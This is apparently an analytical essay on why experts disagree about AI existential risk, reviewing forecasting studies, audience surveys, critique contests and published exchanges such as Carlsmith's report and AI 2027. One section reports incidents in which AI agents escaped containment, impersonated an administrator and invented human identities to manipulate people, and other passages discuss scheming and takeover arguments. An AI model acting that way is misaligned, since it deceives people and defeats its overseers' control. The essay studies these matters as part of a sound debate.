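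Conditional forecasts like these are unreliable. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%, but after about an hour the median was 17%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several later lowered them because policymakers had started paying attention.

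### The cruxes in late 2026

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have announced that leading models have all three abilities. But Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the software environments meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks, sometimes under a name that looked almost identical to an administrator's. In another, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

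These incidents come closer to satisfying another question in the table, about developers disabling a system that seeks power. They probably meet the criteria for power-seeking, which include hacking and trying to manipulate people without being told to. The question also requires that a developer then tried to disable or destroy one of these systems, which is less clear.

People already interpret the incidents differently. Moody objects that calling the agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides other important issues. METR's president stressed in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A sceptic and a concerned participant could both accept those facts and still disagree about whether they show a tendency to seek power or a failure of ordinary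 computer security.

A "no" from METR in 2030 may also be less reassuring than participants assumed in 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a dangerous ability is hard to measure, failing to find it is weaker evidence that a model lacks it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The crux was expected to narrow the gap mainly by making the concerned group less worried after a "no", so a less reassuring "no" would probably narrow it less.

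It is unclear whether the 22 participants have changed their forecasts since May 2023. They have had a lot of new evidence, much of it on the speed of AI progress, which the researchers thought was an important source of the disagreement. One of the cruxes is what the tournament's superforecasters will think when researchers survey them again in 2030.

### Who predicted AI progress better

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

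| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of these four questions, the experts assigned the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are far from independent and the true figure is much lower.

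Expecting rapid change did not always make the experts more accurate. They were further off than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

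Participants who had forecast more accurately did not rate the long-run risks higher or lower than other participants did. But accuracy differed so little between the groups of participants that any link would have been hard to detect, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. On the AI questions alone, the results are evidence against the superforecasters' expectations. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's estimate.

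### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers respond differently from people who have argued about AI for years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. After that, the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

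About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing from a set of ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most gave the same answer both times, but 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

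| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what we would expect if people respond to arguments that are new to them, since the experts had presumably already taken Soares's case into account and the newcomers had not. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers at all, so the paper is right to treat the fall among experts as tentative. The survey also didn't ask about familiarity until after the event, and what people heard there might have changed how they rated their earlier knowledge.

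The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among those with little earlier familiarity, and it rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But watching a speaker answer objections could equally have reassured the audience. The event can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group that heard weaker answers or heard a sceptic answer a worried questioner.

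The audience was also unusual. People who come to hear that AI will kill everyone are probably already interested in the idea, and this audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to give higher answers after the talk, even though their answers were anonymous. An equally good talk by an optimist might have lowered newcomers' estimates.

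### Experts who have not heard the arguments

Many people who work on AI may be newcomers to this dispute. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gain resources. Of those surveyed, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which does not fit this figure.)

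Field found two clusters of opinion among respondents. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw future AI as an agent that might resist. The first group knew less about AI safety and tended to think the catastrophic risks were overstated. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

Field suggests that safety advocates should start by explaining their basic concepts. That would help if people are unconcerned because they don't know the concepts, but sceptics may not know them because they were already unconcerned and stopped reading early. Before the Harvard event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Both groups had gaps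 in their knowledge, as the safety researchers knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the others did.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

Some AI professionals may disagree because they do not know the other side's arguments, but this cannot explain much of the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and both groups could state the other's main arguments.

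The concerned participants had probably heard most of the arguments before. A researcher who has worked on AI safety for years has heard that killing everyone is hard and that long chains of reasoning often fail. If she has already allowed for these points, hearing them again gives her no reason to change her mind. This explanation fits the sceptics less well, because the organisers deliberately gave them extra material, some of which must have been new to at least some of them.

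The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. For example, if extinction needs five steps, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.24%. If survival needs three steps, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 27%. Both sets of steps sound reasonable, but the answers differ by a factor of more than 100. Both calculations also assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because an AI system that could take one step towards extinction would be more likely to manage the next. Koçak and colleagues likewise found that claims about causes were the most common source of disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

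Part of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. People who differ this much about the pace of change can disagree about how urgent the same argument is.

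The study found little sign that arguing pushed the groups apart. No concerned participant became more worried, the sceptics moved in both directions, and the gap between the groups narrowed slightly. But the study tracked forecasts and not how certain participants were of their views, so it did not test whether arguing entrenched those views by making participants surer of them or harder to persuade next time.

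One group may have been right to keep its estimate, but the result would probably have been much the same whichever group was wrong. The fact that a group kept its estimate after eight weeks of arguing with capable opponents is therefore almost no evidence that the estimate is correct.

A low estimate requires more confidence than a high one. If a sceptic thought there was a 5% chance that the concerned group had assessed the evidence correctly and the risk was 20%, her own estimate would have to be at least 1%. An estimate of 0.12% means she thinks the chance that they are right is at most 0.6%, after two months of discussion with people whose arguments she can describe accurately. A concerned participant whose estimate is 20% can still think the sceptics are quite likely to be right.

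The sceptics can reasonably reply that the organisers chose the concerned group for its high estimates, so its agreement is not independent evidence, and that the same reasoning would force people to take seriously every disaster a few thoughtful people predict. They could support that reply by checking how often predictions of upheaval based on similar chains of argument have come true. A rate of about one in 200 would justify their confidence, but if the rate was one in 20, most of them should have raised their estimates.

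## The published record of critiques and replies on AI risk and AI optimism

The forecasting study asked participants for numerical estimates before and after they argued. People who publish critiques and replies rarely give such estimates, but anyone can check what they wrote. Five questions help in reading these exchanges: who chose the critic, what the defenders said beforehand would change their view, who judged the reply, what changed afterwards, and whether anyone recorded the change. A community that chooses its own critic can pick one who is easy to answer, and defenders who judge their own replies will usually find them good enough.

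Three of the nine cases below began with an invitation to criticize. In 2022 the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the work on AI risk, held a contest for criticism of itself. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its staff's views on AI. It had earlier asked outsiders to review a report by one of its researchers, Joe Carlsmith, on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe.

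The other six exchanges began without an invitation. On the risk side, the researcher Katja Grace listed gaps in the standard argument, the pseudonymous physicist titotal attacked the timelines model behind the AI 2027 scenario, and reviewers criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Swoboda and colleagues answered popular arguments against existential risk. On the optimists' side, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it is a "normal technology".

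| Case | Who chose the critic | What defenders said beforehand | Who judged | What changed | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism contest | Anyone could enter | They wanted entries that changed judges' minds | Members of the movement | Some charity estimates and advice | In part |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Anyone could enter | Judges' starting credences and scoring rules | The funder's staff | Judges' views, but not much | Without numbers |
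| Carlsmith's report | The funder, his employer | No clear threshold | Carlsmith | His estimate rose from 5% to over 10% | Yes |
| Grace's counterarguments | Grace, an insider | No clear threshold | Readers | Unclear | No |
| AI 2027 timelines model | titotal, uninvited | No clear threshold | The model's authors | Corrections, then a new model with later dates | Yes |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Reviewers and their editors | No clear threshold | The authors' colleagues | Main claim unchanged | Replies only |
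| Popular arguments against risk | Swoboda and colleagues | No clear threshold | Swoboda and colleagues | Unclear | No |
| Belrose and Pope | The critics themselves | No clear threshold | Each side separately | Unclear | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The AI 2027 authors | No clear threshold | Both sides together | A joint list of agreements | Yes |

These are well-known exchanges, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often people in either camp change their minds. Someone who changes her mind privately does not appear in the published record. An author may also be right to correct a detail and keep her conclusion, if the conclusion never depended much on that detail. A "no" in the last column therefore means only that outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism had any effect, not that anyone was stubborn.

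### Prizes for criticising effective altruism

*Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) offered $100,000 for critical work on the movement's ideas and organisations. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. They considered how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, but also seven virtues, such as being constructive and knowing the existing replies.

Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known forecast of when AI will match human abilities won one of the top prizes, worth $20,000. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could be scaled up that far. She also doubted that anyone could describe a set of designs that was sure to include a successful one and small enough to search. The judges considered these objections central but complained that the review gave little help to people who had to make decisions before the objections were resolved.

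The clearest recorded change came from GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. An entry that won $1,000 argued that GiveWell had ignored how the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. GiveWell agreed that allowing for this would lower its estimate, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. The critics had recalculated a specific number, so GiveWell could see what it had got wrong.

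Larger changes may take longer. One judge, who read 170 entries, wrote that a fundamental challenge alters how people notice things and can change their outlook over about three years, by which time they have forgotten where the idea came from. If he is right, a list of winners published a month after the deadline would miss the most important effects. But if people forget the source of an idea, their change in outlook can't serve as evidence that the contest worked.

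The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered an essay criticising the contest itself. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the movement rarely questioned, including that good can be measured and that people should work together as a movement. He argued that the rules implicitly discouraged entrants from questioning them. An entry could count as "critical" even if it concluded that its target was broadly right, and the judges preferred entries that recommended realistic actions, which is hard to do when criticising a movement's foundations.

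The essay won $1,000. The organisers normally excluded judges with a conflict of interest over an entry, but they could not do so here because every judge had one. At least one judge stepped aside anyway. Mowshowitz later called the essay largely a failed experiment and said he didn't think it had changed minds. He added that winning a lesser prize had, in a sense, proved his point. The prize proves little, because the judges might have given a small prize to a good essay they disagreed with or to a weak one they found amusing.

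A commenter thought Mowshowitz had been too hard on himself, because the contest had missed a disaster. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then one of the movement's largest donors. One essay warned that relying on very rich donors like him gave the movement a reason to avoid awkward questions about them. It won no prize, although a judge publicly recommended it after the results were announced. FTX collapsed about six weeks later, in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

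The essay did not predict fraud, and many people with more at stake than the judges also missed it. Still, this is a rare case in which a serious weakness later became clear to everyone. The contest attracted a relevant warning, but the judges ranked it below 31 other entries, so surviving the contest was poor evidence that the movement had no serious faults.

Scott Alexander replied to Mowshowitz in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. A reader had compared the contest to one in which the Catholic Church asks people to point out its sins but has cardinals judge the entries by Church teaching. Alexander thought this was a good point and responded with the example of a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism. The pastor hopes to hear that he sings off-key or that the picnics run out of food, but someone tells him there is no God.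 Alexander thinks the pastor can fairly say he wanted a different kind of criticism, provided he made this clear beforehand and has at some point thought responsibly about whether God exists.

Alexander also argued that specific criticisms are more likely to be new, since members of the movement have heard the sweeping objections many times and have stayed because they disagree with them. He believes that some organisations sincerely want to know what they are doing wrong, and that cynics are too quick to call this a pretence.

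Alexander is probably right about the sincerity, and a group that reopened its basic beliefs every week would get little done. But a contest tests a belief only if the judges would let an entry overturn it, so a group that has invited criticism only of its practices cannot later say that its basic beliefs survived open criticism.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy's contest came closer to a proper test because it published the judges' probability estimates at the start. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for six essays on either of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, by 2043. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2070. The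 judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts.

The contest's judges were anonymous employees of Open Philanthropy. David Thorstad, a philosopher who often criticises effective altruism, asked for outside judges. He said social scientists would think a contest like this unlikely to change the group's views much and quite likely to reinforce them. He added that a foundation offering a scientific prize usually puts at most one or two of its own staff on the panel.

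Schukraft replied that he worried about groupthink too, and that staff might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone with a very different outlook. But he said the contest was meant to improve the foundation's own thinking, and an outsider could not say what had changed a staff member's mind. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may differ from those that are compelling. Both had a point, and the contest could have met both aims by having staff report how much each essay changed their views while outside experts judged whether its arguments were sound.

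*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, September 2023) named six winners from 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, because people who expect either explosive growth or extinction have less reason to save. Since rates were low, they argued, either investors were wrong or such AI was not close.

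Pope won the other first prize. Some researchers worried about AI risk expect AI to improve suddenly and escape its training, much as humans outgrew the aims that evolution gave them. Pope argued that human abilities improved suddenly because culture let people pass on what they had learned, while most of what earlier animals learned was lost when they died. AI training already keeps what a system learns, so he saw no reason to expect the same sudden improvement. Among the other winners, one put the chance of AI systems deceiving their trainers at below 1% by default, and another estimated the risk of a takeover from historical base rates.

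The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, which the foundation called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute the previous December, although it had not specifically funded the tournament.

When a reader asked how much the contest had changed the foundation's views, Schukraft said that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of the risk than the judges, because the foundation had been looking for the best challenges to its position. Another reader then asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate, as envisaged in the rules, but no answer appears beneath the question.

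Thorstad was therefore partly right. The judges' views moved little, but they gave the prizes to people who disagreed with them, and nothing suggests that they became more confident. Moving little could be reasonable, since staff who had worked on AI for years had probably heard versions of most of the arguments. The foundation could have shown how far the judges moved by asking them for their two probabilities again and publishing the new ranges. It didn't, so outsiders can't distinguish a judge who went from 30% to 25% from one who stayed at 30%.

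Readers also disputed the choice of winners. Some said markets obviously did not expect AGI and that this revealed little about when it would arrive. One defended the interest-rate essay, arguing that investors lose money if they are wrong. Another suggested that news of AGI might make people keener to invest, which could lower interest rates and undermine the essay's prediction.

A third-prize essay by Alex Bates put the risk at about 1.6%, a figure that depended heavily on how Bates averaged different people's estimates. Suppose three forecasters say 0.1%, 2% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 17.4%. If we convert the estimates to odds, multiply them and take the cube root, we get a risk of about 2.7%. One commenter said the second method often does better in forecasting competitions, but another said the ordinary average of Bates's data was 9.7%. Two commenters thought a bigger problem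 was that Bates treated the stages leading to catastrophe as independent.

The judges did not say which arguments had persuaded them. Schukraft explained that they sometimes rewarded an essay for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected, so a prize could mean either that an objection was strong or that it was easy to answer. Mowshowitz worried that, without this information, almost nobody would know what to do with the results. The students who resisted arguments labelled "strongest" became more certain, and readers who see someone refute a prize-winning essay may be falsely reassured in the same way.

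### Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Carlsmith's report, released in April 2021, broke the risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises are that (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) building systems with the right aims will be much harder than building ones that only look attractive; (4) some systems with the wrong aims will seek power and do great damage; (5) these systems will end up disempowering humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. His six probabilities multiply to about 5%.

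Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and asked them for rough probabilities in preference to words such as "plausible" (Open Philanthropy questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*). Carlsmith (2021) published most of the reviews, with his replies to some, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. An economist declined to make a review public in that format, and two other reviewers remained anonymous. The table shows some of the reviewers' answers and the final figures from a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report later.

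| | AI by 2070 | Incentives | Hard to align | Great damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
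| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, median | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Nate Soares gave the highest estimate, more than 77%, which is almost four million times Thorstad's. Open Philanthropy clearly did not choose only friendly reviewers, and this variety is the best feature of the exercise.

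The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the last three premises. They thought the first three were jointly twice as likely as he did (42% against 21%), but the last three about 50 times less likely (0.5% against 25%). They expected powerful AI systems that would be hard to align, but doubted that such systems would do great damage and take control from humanity, and that this would amount to an existential catastrophe. An argument about how fast AI is improving would therefore not have addressed most of their disagreement with Carlsmith. The last premise partly concerns values, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters about it.

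In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to over 10%, although seven of the first ten reviewers had given figures below 5%. In a later essay, he explained that he had noticed a problem in his own numbers. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, so an overall risk of 5% meant a risk of only 8% if they did. He did not expect to feel 92% sure of survival when he was actually facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion.

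This is a good example of a recorded revision, because Carlsmith gave the old number, the new one and a reason that others can check. The reason is open to dispute, though, since it relies on how frightened he expects to be. He raised this objection himself, noting that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash just because she expects to panic on board. He decided to trust his future self because he would have much more information by then. A sceptic could accept his arithmetic and still think 8% was the better estimate.

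Some reviewers thought the report's structure pushed estimates down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report's 5% estimate "much too low". *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by Lifland, argued that the report should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. People who multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises may also forget that each premise is more likely if the earlier ones are true, or may avoid giving any of them a very high probability.

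There is some evidence for this complaint. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. The second gap is weaker evidence because the product of a group's medians need not equal its median overall estimate. Neither comparison shows which figure is more accurate.

Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, was uneasy about blaming the method whenever a chain of premises produced a low estimate. The estimate may be low because a catastrophe needs several things to happen. Sempere suggested giving some probability to both explanations, and thought on balance that AI risk did depend on several steps. A community that blames the method for low estimates but accepts high ones cannot be reassured by any such calculation.

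After the superforecasters finished, Carlsmith wrote that he had updated somewhat, but not heavily, towards their views. Their written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters about the distant future, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk was lower. He also recognised that conservation of expected evidence required him to move some way towards them, but he didn't say how far his estimate had moved. In 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, a decision he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

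### Uninvited criticism of the case for risk

Some of the most careful criticism of the case for AI risk comes from people who are worried about it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace listed gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that these goals will be bad, and that the future will therefore be bad. For example, a system may be useful without pursuing goals single-mindedly. An AI system's values may differ from ours so little that the result is still good. People working with ordinary software may also be able to compete with systems that act on their own.

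One of her objections was that the argument proves too much. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they often pursue goals other than the good of humanity, so the argument seems to imply that they should already have destroyed us. Researchers worried about AI can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and cannot copy themselves, but they then have to explain why these differences matter so much. That explanation is more useful than the original argument because it identifies properties of AI systems that researchers can study.

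Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied within weeks by restating the case in a form they thought avoided several of Grace's objections. A better version is progress if the original had real gaps, but it also makes it hard to judge who was right, because Grace had criticised one argument and they had defended another. Grace remained worried, and two months later she published an essay urging people to consider slowing AI down. This is consistent with thinking that an argument has gaps but that the risk is still too high.

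The dispute over AI 2027 produced a clearer result. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, together with a model of when AI would become better than humans at coding. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal examined the model's equations and code. One version assumed that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 months and the one after that about four, so infinitely many doublings take only 50 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a fixed date, and much of what readers might attribute to data comes from the assumption about the curve's shape.

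Lifland replied on behalf of Kokotajlo and himself. He accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median date. He later added a note that the corrections might plausibly move it significantly after all. In December 2025 the team published a new model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The team attributed most of the change to assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point, and titotal had criticised how the old model handled those speed-ups.

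This is among the best evidence that criticism can affect the worried camp. An uninvited outsider checked the work, the authors admitted errors within days, and anyone can compare the two models. The critique may not have caused the whole three-year delay, since the authors had other reasons to rebuild the model and had more data by then. They also kept their main view that AI could become extremely dangerous within years, which the delay does little to refute.

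*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, drew criticism from people who take AI risk seriously. Clara Collier, an editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected that the book did not properly defend the idea that AI abilities would suddenly leap ahead. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, made a similar objection and also thought the book relied too heavily on comparing AI training to evolution, because developers can test and shape AI systems in ways that have no counterpart in evolution.

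Colleagues of the authors answered both reviewers. Max Harms argued that the book's conclusion does not depend on a sudden leap, since people could lose control of AI systems that improved gradually. If he is right, Collier's objection does not refute the conclusion. But the dispute then depends on whether people would get enough useful warnings during gradual improvement to correct their mistakes, and replies about sudden leaps do not settle that question.

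Swoboda and colleagues chose which of their opponents' arguments to examine. Besides the Distraction Argument, they examined the claim that the danger lies in human failings, such as misuse, and the claim that people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe, which they called the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. This last argument bears directly on how large the risk is and resembles the superforecasters' doubts about disempowerment, so a successful answer to it would count for more than an answer to the Distraction Argument. It would count for even more if people who hold the view had supplied or accepted the version of the argument being answered.

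### Optimists and their critics

Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1% in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside an AI system and adjust the whole system after each mistake. Nobody has this kind of access to a human brain, yet parents and societies bring up mostly decent people.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is much more worried about AI, published a detailed response. Part of it addressed whether the essay's arguments were correct, but he thought two other points mattered more. The first was that even if controlling AI were technically easy, competition might lead some developers not to bother. The second was that most of the essay's reasoning would no longer apply if future systems learned very differently from current language models. Byrnes, like Harms in the reply to Collier, argued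 that the danger would remain even if the objection succeeded. That can be a fair reply, but someone who uses it should still become slightly less worried each time.

In 2024 Belrose and Pope criticized another argument for AI risk. Some researchers had argued that training will probably produce a schemer, because there are many more ways for a system to behave well as part of a scheme than out of sincere helpfulness. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would predict that AI systems fail on new examples. Many more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and succeed elsewhere, yet trained systems usually succeed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things, and that the argument they refuted was therefore one nobody should make.

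The two sides could have made this exchange more useful by agreeing on what each version of the counting argument predicts for small systems, which researchers can train and inspect. Without such predictions, readers who lack technical training learn only that each side thinks the other has misunderstood. Neither Belrose and Pope nor their main critics appear to have given a revised estimate of the overall risk as a result of these exchanges.

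In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They rejected the idea of a sudden jump to uncontrollable superintelligence and thought societies should focus mainly on becoming more resilient. The AI 2027 team disagreed. In an essay written with Scott Alexander, they argued that AI which automates research could escape these limits, and that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies.

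The two teams then wrote a joint article about what they agreed on. Both accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of it, and that this stronger form would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that it might not arrive within the decade, that AI alignment was still unsolved, and that companies should be more transparent. Each side had to describe the other's views in terms the other approved, which is close to passing an Ideological Turing Test.

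The article mostly clarified positions and does not show that anyone changed their mind. It resolved some disputes that rested on wording, such as whether calling AI "normal" meant it would be unimportant. The two teams still disagreed about whether a much stronger form of AI was close and how quickly it could transform the world. Both have made falsifiable claims about the next few years, so this disagreement is easier to test than most.

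In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. A critic might call this a retreat, but it could equally be a fuller statement of the same position, because the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan could help readers decide by listing the 2025 expectations they now think were wrong, and the AI 2027 authors could do the same for their scenario.

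### Changes of mind on the record

Many of the best-known changes of mind about AI came after new systems appeared, rather than after critiques. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 and said he no longer thought that AI surpassing humans was 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, described a similar change that year. When Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave a 25% chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2070. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible.

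Some people have also explained in detail how their estimates changed. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reports that its author's estimate of the risk rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. The author had given a probability to each of 11 claims that would count against a catastrophe, such as that a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would spare us, and later changed some of those probabilities. The earlier calculation came to about 37.5%, but the author thought this far too high and reduced it to 3.38% to allow for possible biases.

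Others have revised their views in the less alarming direction. The AI 2027 team's later dates are one example. Alex Turner, who proved theorems showing that ideal decision-makers often seek power, later warned against treating those theorems as good evidence about how trained AI systems will behave. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later called his own already low estimate of one in five million "too generous". Thorstad also doubted that anyone was in a position to estimate the risk sensibly. These changes attract less attention than a famous scientist's alarm, so a list compiled from memory or news reports will probably contain too few of them.

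Repeatedly becoming more worried about AI does not by itself show bias. Carlsmith gives the example, suggested by Grace, of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, she thinks there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, even though she still expects to survive. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe can expect to become more worried for a while.

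However, such a rise has a limit. The woman in the boat should not jump to 50% when she sees no sign, because she expected to see none. In general, people should think there is at most a one in *x* chance that their estimate will ever become *x* times as high. The author who went from 3.38% to 17.42% should beforehand have expected at most a 19% chance of ever reaching that figure. Thorstad's original estimate implied at most a 0.01% chance that he would ever put the risk at 0.2% or more.

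Carlsmith applies the same limit to people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever lower it to 99%. He also recalls a worried researcher who made the same mistake as the witch trials by accepting experimental evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort.

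## Review practices that could make criticism of alignment claims a real test

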